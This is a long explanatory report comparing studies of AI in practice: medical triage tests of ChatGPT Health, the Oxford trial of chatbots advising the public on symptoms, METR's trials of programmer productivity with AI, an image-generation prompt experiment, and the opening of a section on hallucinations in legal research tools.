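The two judges also disagreed. On the same 24 free-text replies to the four emergency cases in their original wording, one judge's grades put under-triage at 46% and the other's at 25%. This 21-point gap is larger than the 19-point difference between this format and the exact prompt.

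The group writes that "identical advice" counts as an emergency when given as a letter and as a miss when given as prose. But the letters and the free-text answers came from separate runs, so the models may have given more urgent advice when they had to choose a letter. Asking for a letter at the end of each free-text reply would have shown whether a model that wrote "be seen today" would also choose D.

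The doctors disagree about whether same-day advice was good enough. The doctor who checked the Macquarie results rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, including both of those about the emergency cases without measurements. That doctor did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the patient there, according to Medical Economics.

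If the Macquarie doctor is right, 28 of Mount Sinai's 33 misses are due to faulty test items. One doctor's opinion is not enough to overrule three doctors who agreed with each other and worked from published guidelines. Still, the label D is easier to defend for the case with measurements, where the blood test points to failing lungs, than for the other case, where Mount Sinai removed the measurements but kept D as the required answer.

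### The same messages given to other models

An appendix to the Macquarie paper has the best evidence on whether the format can explain ChatGPT Health's failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 original versions of the asthma and DKA messages without measurements, and kept the forced letter and every other instruction. The table compares how many times each model recommended emergency care with Mount Sinai's results.

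| System | Asthma | DKA |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

GPT-5.2 chose D for the asthma patient every time in the format blamed for ChatGPT Health's failure, so something about ChatGPT Health must have contributed to its result. Mount Sinai's log lists the underlying model as "gpt-5-mini thinking", which suggests a smaller model than GPT-5.2. The product's own instructions may also have contributed.

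This weakens an inference that the Macquarie group still draws. The group argues that if frontier models reliably recommend emergency care in free text, the product's failures probably come from its configuration and the test format, not from a general weakness in reasoning. But a small model may lack an ability that a large one has. ChatGPT Health's written explanations don't suggest that its letter answers hid emergency advice either. The published asthma samples included advice to get "prompt" evaluation and reassurance that the patients were not in obvious respiratory failure.

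Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for DKA in all 8 versions without a reassuring remark from family or friends, but in only 1 of the 8 versions with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues had concluded that strong medical signs keep such remarks from affecting the recommendation in clear cases. That may be true of ChatGPT Health, but it evidently isn't true of every model.

### What follow-up questions might change

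Neither group let the conversation continue after the first reply. In Study 2, about 60% of the free-text replies made their advice on seeking more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. The Macquarie group therefore describes its free-text condition as the first turn of a conversation that does not continue.

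The cases with measurements roughly suggest what might happen in the second turn, because they include some of the facts that the replies asked for. When DKA was described in the patient's wording, 3 or 6 of 12 free-text replies counted as emergency advice without measurements, depending on the judge, and all 12 did with them. For asthma, the count rose from 0 to 7 or 8. This supports OpenAI's argument, at least for these six models and for patients who can take the readings and report back. But on DKA, ChatGPT Health made no mistakes without measurements and under-triaged the case in 5 of 16 replies with them.

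Several later triage tests still used a single message, including *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) and *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, which lists this among its limitations. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) came closer to a conversation by rebuilding medical consultations so that the patient reveals the facts in up to three stages. It tested 11 models at each stage. The models answered in free text, and GPT-5.5 sorted the answers into four actions: asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care.

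This scheme counts same-day care as urgent care, so "be seen today" would count as correct in an emergency. The models recommended urgent care in 73% of the situations that required it, and in 76% when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With that instruction, their accuracy was 58% across all stages and 74% at the last stage, when they had all the facts. The last stage also has a different mix of right answers, so the extra facts may not explain the whole gain.

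OpenAI's defence assumes a model will ask for the facts it lacks. Hua and colleagues found that when the right action was to ask for more information, only 19% of replies counted as doing so. With the short instruction, the figure was 33.5%. The usual mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment without asking first.

These figures may understate how often the models ask questions, because each reply could receive only one label. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT "I feel dizzy", it gave advice on self-care, listed reasons to call an ambulance, and ended with some questions. A grader who must choose one action for that reply may well choose the advice. The test also supplied each new set of facts whether or not the model had asked for it, so it can show how a model's advice changes with more information, but not how much a patient would gain from the model's questions.

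## The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

The tests of ChatGPT Health used written cases, so they couldn't show what people choose to tell a chatbot or what they do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) studied both in a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Given the full text of a medical case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people who used their usual methods did better.

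This is an interaction failure, a bad result caused by how a person and a system interact, even though the system does well when given the full facts. Some commentators blamed the users for leaving out facts, but the Oxford group replied that a medical adviser should ask for them.

### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Others describe a cold, gallstones, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Each scenario also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

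Participants chose the health service they needed from five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to that choice. The three doctors had agreed on one right service for each scenario. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers, and a participant's answer about conditions was correct if it named any condition on the four doctors' combined list.

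The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

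| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

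The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group scored at most about 48%. Across all four groups, 43.0% of answers on the choice of service were right, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group.

On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to people's choice of health service, which matters more to their safety.

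The models were not very good at choosing a service either. Alone, they were right 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who passed on every fact and followed every recommendation would still often have gone to the wrong place. This is in line with a review of 19 studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), in which language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. Better communication would help much more with naming the condition than with deciding where to go.

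The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between the models and the participants in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances to be right than the participants, who named 1.33 conditions on average.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, but in the other 9 the model had only the incomplete first account. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about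 36% to 70%.

Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full text. Missing facts could explain a drop of that size, but the models also made their own mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and also the Australian emergency number.

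In one example, two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o in similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The other had still reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Those symptoms also suggest meningitis, so the model had enough information to recommend urgent care, and its reply could have included a question about how the headache began.

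Participants then left about half or more of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations but in under 34.5% of final answers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3, at least as many correct answers were lost at this step as before it, and with Command R+ at least twice as many. The facts that participants didn't give the chatbot therefore explain at most half of the problem.

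Participants had difficulty picking out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would judge a person's, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

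An earlier German trial tested this last step separately. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, had 600 people read a real patient's account of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. The participants then saw advice that the researchers had already obtained by entering the case into either Ada, a symptom-checking app, or ChatGPT, and chose again. Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, the share was 54.8% before and 54.2% after.

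ChatGPT had received the whole account, so missing facts cannot explain why its advice did not help. Ada's result also shows that laypeople can benefit from on-screen advice. These figures alone do not show whether ChatGPT's advice was wrong or people failed to use good advice.

### Exams and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the trial's results. They added these comparisons after registering their plan for the trial.

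One test used 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. The questions came from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

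The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some scenarios had few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one more or one fewer correct answer would move the score by 17 points. But the gap between the models' scores on the questions and the results people got using them is too large to come from this, and a pass mark on such questions clearly doesn't ensure that the public will get good results from a model.

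In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario and an instruction to act as someone without medical knowledge, then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients did much better than the real participants, choosing the right service 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

The simulated patients also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing the right service, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores had no relationship. Each of these estimates rests on ten scenarios and is imprecise. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right service either every time or never.

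Even the simulated patients did far worse at naming conditions than the models did with the full text. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this gap, because GPT-4o played the patients and had the whole case, although its instructions to use simple language and short messages may have contributed. Some of the loss in the trial may therefore come from splitting the facts and the medical knowledge between two parties, whether the patient is human or simulated.

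The Oxford simulation used one prompt from 2024, so it does not settle what simulation can do. Records of real conversations could improve simulated patients. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 health conversations between real users and chatbots. They found incomplete context and leading questions there too, so the omissions in Oxford were not just caused by role-play. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that uses these records to set how many messages a user sends, and varies how much the user discloses at the start. This should produce more varied patients than the Oxford prompt did, but they still have to be compared with real people to see whether they make the same mistakes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides 909 human conversations for such checks, but they are about mathematics tutoring and writing documents.

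### Who should have supplied the missing facts?

Some coverage of the trial blamed the users. The Decoder headlined its article *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. In *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren't getting the right answers?* (2026), DHInsights wrote of chatbots that patients "aren't really good at using them yet".

This view has some merit. The participants had all the facts in front of them. One seems to have deliberately held some back to test the model's suggestions later. Several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. A doctor would also struggle to recognise gallstones without knowing where the pain was.

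Bean and colleagues reply that doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Evidence of how much this interview contributes comes from a 1975 study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). Doctors in the study made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history, and for 66 of 80 new patients it matched the diagnosis finally accepted.

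The control group is the trial's best evidence against blaming the users alone. Its members came from the same population, read the same scenarios and knew no more medicine than the chatbot users, yet they named relevant conditions more often. A lack of medical knowledge therefore cannot explain the difference. A defender of the chatbots could answer that people have had decades to practise searching the web, and that results will improve as they get used to chatbots.

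That defence would be stronger if people with practice or a few minutes of instruction got much better results from the same model, or if users in the transcripts ignored the model when it asked for the decisive fact. The system would be at fault if the same people did better with a model that asked more questions, or if a doctor typing into the same chat window got them to provide the missing facts. The comparison with a doctor would be especially informative, but the Oxford trial did not include it.

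The nearest substitute comes from psychiatry, where *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in a simulated clinic. The models matched or beat the experts on diagnostic rigour and expressing empathy, but the experts scored 4.25 for the professionalism of their interviewing, which includes gathering information efficiently, and the best model scored 3.72. This suggests that a skilled human interviewer would have learned more than the chatbots did, although a simulated clinic differs from a worried person's chat at home.

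Models can also reach the right diagnosis without asking what a doctor should. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025) reported that Baidu's ERNIE Bot correctly diagnosed 77.3% of cases in 384 simulated consultations about angina and asthma, outperforming human primary care providers in China. Other models the team tested were similarly accurate but followed clinical checklists poorly. Skipping the checklist is dangerous when the diagnosis depends on a fact the patient would not think to mention, though it does little harm when the patient's story is typical.

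Researchers could answer part of the question without a new trial, because Bean and colleagues have published all 1,800 Oxford conversations. For each one, they could record which important fact was missing, whether the model asked for it and whether the participant answered. The published count of 7 participants who added symptoms later does not separate those who answered a question from those who volunteered the information. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) is a small step in this direction. Two raters assessed twelve of the conversations with an instrument designed for doctors, but had trouble agreeing on how to apply it. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

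For a product offered to the public, it is fair to count a missing fact against the system if it never asked for it, and against the user if the system asked clearly and got no answer. Someone with a bad headache can't be expected to know that its sudden start matters. GPT-4o evidently had this information, because it used the fact when a participant happened to mention it. The models in the trial had enough medical knowledge to recognise nearly all of the conditions, but by this rule they were poor at advising the people who had them.

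### Newer models and systems that ask

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and the three models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models ask for the information they need. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message. In one, a patient who has been vomiting suggests food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). They gave the cases to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an OpenAI model chosen to resemble ChatGPT. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first,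 the number fell to 0 of 12.

The instruction made the models ask questions earlier, but not always the right ones. In further runs, another model played the patient and, apart from a few scripted remarks, gave medical facts only in reply to questions. The models learned about the diabetes before the scripted remark about insulin in 1 of 3 runs without the instruction and in none of the 3 with it. But in all six runs of a case of calf pain, they learned about the long car journey that pointed to a blood clot. The models recognised the danger once they knew the decisive facts.

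Four cases, each run once per model and condition, are far too few to estimate how often this happens. The patient was also simulated, but that matters less here than in the Oxford comparison, because the test was mainly whether the model would ask about diabetes at all. By the rule above, these count as system failures. A company can partly fix them by adding such an instruction to its product, since a patient would not think to write one.

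ChatGPT itself, running GPT-5.5, did ask about major medical conditions when Hua and colleagues sent it the message about food poisoning. But as in its reply about dizziness, it left these questions, its most important ones, to the end of a long message. A sick person might well have stopped reading by then, so ChatGPT did not ask them clearly.

People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before it gives advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context first. In a randomised, blinded study, participants rated it more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary AI. Across the group's studies, participants valued being asked such questions, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

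Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether people make better decisions. In the Oxford trial, participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they named fewer relevant conditions and chose the right service no more often.

It is therefore still unclear whether the gap between models alone and people using them has narrowed. A Chinese trial could help to answer this. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to give 6,360 participants one of 48 cases each, to work through with DeepSeek's V3 model, its R1 model or a search engine. The team also tested models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry, last updated that November, gives no results. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide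 randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces an American trial, with the healthcare provider Included Health, that would study the question in actual care rather than written scenarios.

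## Programmers and image makers: how much depends on the user's practice

People in the Oxford trial got poor results from chatbots, and one defence of the chatbots was that these people had too little practice. Programmers are a better group for testing this defence, because many use AI every day and their work leaves detailed records. A 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and some readers blamed the programmers' inexperience with the tool. Later studies found gains, but by then programmers had better models as well as more practice. An experiment with image generators separated the effect of the model from the effect of users' prompts.

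### Slower with AI

METR, the AI evaluation organisation, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers worked on public software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

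The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Developers did not have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. A developer who could tell when AI would waste time could have avoided the delay by working without it. So some of the slowdown came from the developers' misjudgement, whatever the limits of the models.

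### The learning-curve objection

Although 93% of the developers had used tools such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor, and METR gave them just a basic training session. Willison (2025) suggested in a blog post that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that most of the developers were still at the start of it during the trial. A quarter of the developers were faster with AI, and the one with the most Cursor experience was among the best performers.

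The paper had made the same observation. In a passage that Willison quotes, it reports a speed-up for the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience and calls a "high skill ceiling" plausible. One developer is very weak evidence, because even if experience made no difference, the most experienced of the 16 would have had a one-in-four chance of being among the four who got faster. Comparing the 7 who had used Cursor with the 9 who had not would do little to settle whether experience matters, because even with all 16 developers the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

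Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, answered that inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently, because some earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers with no more practice than those in this trial. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provided no evidence about those. Long practice also complicates measurement, because developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. A trial would then show a larger speed-up even if AI had become no more useful to them.

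The paper points to several causes besides skill. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Willison also came to find their familiarity with the code the most striking factor.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 others. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole programming task. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

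Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit of AI. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

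To see how this biases the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for two of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves one hour in ten. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but the first trial gives some reason to doubt this. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers a rough check. Developers were 12% faster with AI on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. This suggests they had some idea of where AI would help, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. When TFD assumed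 that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains, the overall speed-up came to about 20%. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size can't be determined without data on the missing tasks.

The returning developers' improvement can't be credited to practice alone. They had more experience than in the first trial, but they also had newer models and different tools, and they may have chosen different tasks.

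METR's newest experiment, the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and they had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because of the random assignment, differences in skill should not favour either model. However, the result includes the effect of anything people did differently because they had a better model, and it doesn't show how they would have done without AI.

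### Heavy users and doubled output

A study of one company seems at first to support the learning-curve explanation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that output should double with the help of AI. Output, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), rose from an average of 21.2 per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

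Some of that increase reached all developers at the same time, regardless of how much they used AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same that month. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using it, and the rest was associated with accumulated use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

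This may not be learning, however. Accumulated use is counted in lines of code written with AI, so developers who produce more code for any reason also accumulate more use. The average gain also didn't rise steadily over time. It was 1.32-fold after three months, 1.27-fold after six and 1.41-fold after nine. How much people used AI predicted their gain better than how long they had been using it.

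The study by He and colleagues also could not separate the effects of practice from those of better models. Anthropic released three important models during the study, and AI users did not clearly pull further ahead of non-users after any of them. But the comparison is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. A new model may also have helped everyone at once.

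The type of project made a clearer difference. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The developers in METR's first trial worked on large, mature projects, so part of their trouble may have come from the type of work rather than from how they used Cursor.

Programming experience is different from practice with AI, and the evidence is mixed on whether it increases the gains from using AI. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the more experienced got the productivity gains.

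The median size of a pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the company's target for pull requests didn't simply produce smaller ones. The share that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Output rose by the company's measure, but nobody measured how much the extra output was worth.

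### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

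With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. App stores received more new apps, but people did not use new apps any more than before.

Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. As Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%, though the gap is still large.

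Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, the formula for one stage is

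output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A programmer could become excellent at getting code out of an AI and still release little more software, because review and testing would take up the time.

### Replaying one group's prompts on another model

None of these studies can say how much of a gain comes from a better model and how much from people learning to use it. An experiment with image generators in December 2023 was designed to answer that. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a group whose senior members include David Holtz, showed 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it by describing it to an AI. Each person had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, with a bonus for the top fifth. The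 researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. (A third group used DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting.)

Software scored how similar each image was to the target. Since the same prompt can produce different images, the researchers generated ten for each prompt and averaged the scores. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, a modest difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and reused more of their earlier wording.

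To find out where the gain came from, the researchers later ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows how far each combination scored above the DALL-E 2 group's original result.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The top row compares the two models on the same prompts, written by DALL-E 2 users. These users had never seen the newer model, so the gain of 0.0084 must come from the model. The right-hand column shows how prompts from the two groups of users perform on the same model. Because users were randomly assigned to a model, the groups should have been equally skilled on average, and any difference between their prompts comes from the model they had been working with. By this measure, the model accounts for 51% of the improvement and the users' adaptation for about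 48%.

The even split is uncertain. The effect of the prompts has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a rough 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.015, so it could be very small or nearly as large as the whole improvement. The split also depends on which change comes first. Giving DALL-E 2 the newer prompts adds only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Switching to DALL-E 3 then adds the other 0.0144, or 88% of the improvement. The safest conclusion is that the longer prompts helped because the new model could use the extra detail.

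This kind of skill is partly an adaptation to the model. The participants had no special training and learned by trial and error within one session. The researchers found no clear sign that stronger performers gained more from adapting. The models are now old, and copying a picture is an unusual task, but the method works for other disputes. If critics say a model failed because its users wrote bad prompts, a tester can run an expert's prompts on the same model. A clear improvement would support the critics. If the expert's prompts help only on a newer model, the older model was probably the obstacle.

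### When the product rewrites the prompt

By default, DALL-E 3's developer interface sent each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it before it reached the image model. The researchers suppressed most of this rewriting for the main DALL-E 3 group but left it on for the third group, who did not know about it.

With rewriting, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 fell 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the experiment, mistakenly reports this as a 58% drop in performance relative to the other DALL-E 3 group. The advantage shrank by that much, but the images were only slightly less similar to the target.

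Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details to a prompt or changed its meaning. Such changes make it harder to copy a picture, though they might produce a more attractive one. GPT-4 had no target image to check its changes against, whereas the prompt optimisers in the Stanford benchmark study tried their prompts on practice questions. Someone who judged these participants only by their pictures might have called them poor prompters without realising that the product had altered their prompts.

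### How much faster people think they are

Most users never replay a prompt or time themselves with and without AI, so they have to guess how much it helps. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that matter little. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the project may hardly need one.

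Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial mostly covered different people doing different work, so both results can be true. But the developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason not to take the survey figures at face value.

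More experienced users reported larger gains. They may have gained more or just become more enthusiastic, and a survey cannot distinguish the two. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

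Records of people's work with AI can also mislead. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since the estimate covers only tasks the staff chose to do with AI.

A skilled user's report of tripled speed does not show that the developers in METR's 2025 trial were using Cursor badly. A better test would give everyone the same model and task, but train a randomly chosen group for several weeks beforehand. If the trained group finished much sooner, lack of practice would be a good explanation for the slowdown in METR's trial.

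## Legal research and voting questions: did the testers use the wrong product?

A company whose AI does badly on a test may reply that the testers chose the wrong product. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said this in 2024 after Stanford University researchers reported that its AI did poorly at legal research. The researchers then repeated their test on the product Thomson Reuters had named. Anthropic gave a milder version of this reply in 2026, after a test of voting information in which about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated. The nonprofit behind the test had already compared Claude's answers on two interfaces.

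### 202 legal questions

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis dominate the American legal research market, and both launched research chatbots in late 2023 and early 2024. The chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt so the model can answer from them instead of from memory. The companies advertised this as nearly eliminating hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact.

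To test that claim, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compiled 202 questions for *Hallucination-Free?*, taking 40 from existing collections and writing or adapting the rest. The full set had 80 general questions of law, including some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 about law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a mistake about the law, such as a request for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

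The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the point, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source. For example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be accurate if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established that right, but a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

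This definition is broader than the one some companies use. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim Magesh and colleagues accept only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Their definition is more useful to a lawyer, who can spot an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to find that it says the opposite of what the tool claimed. The grading was also fairly consistent. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample of 48 answers.

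### The product Thomson Reuters preferred

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported that Lexis+ AI was accurate 65% of the time and the Thomson Reuters tool only 19%.

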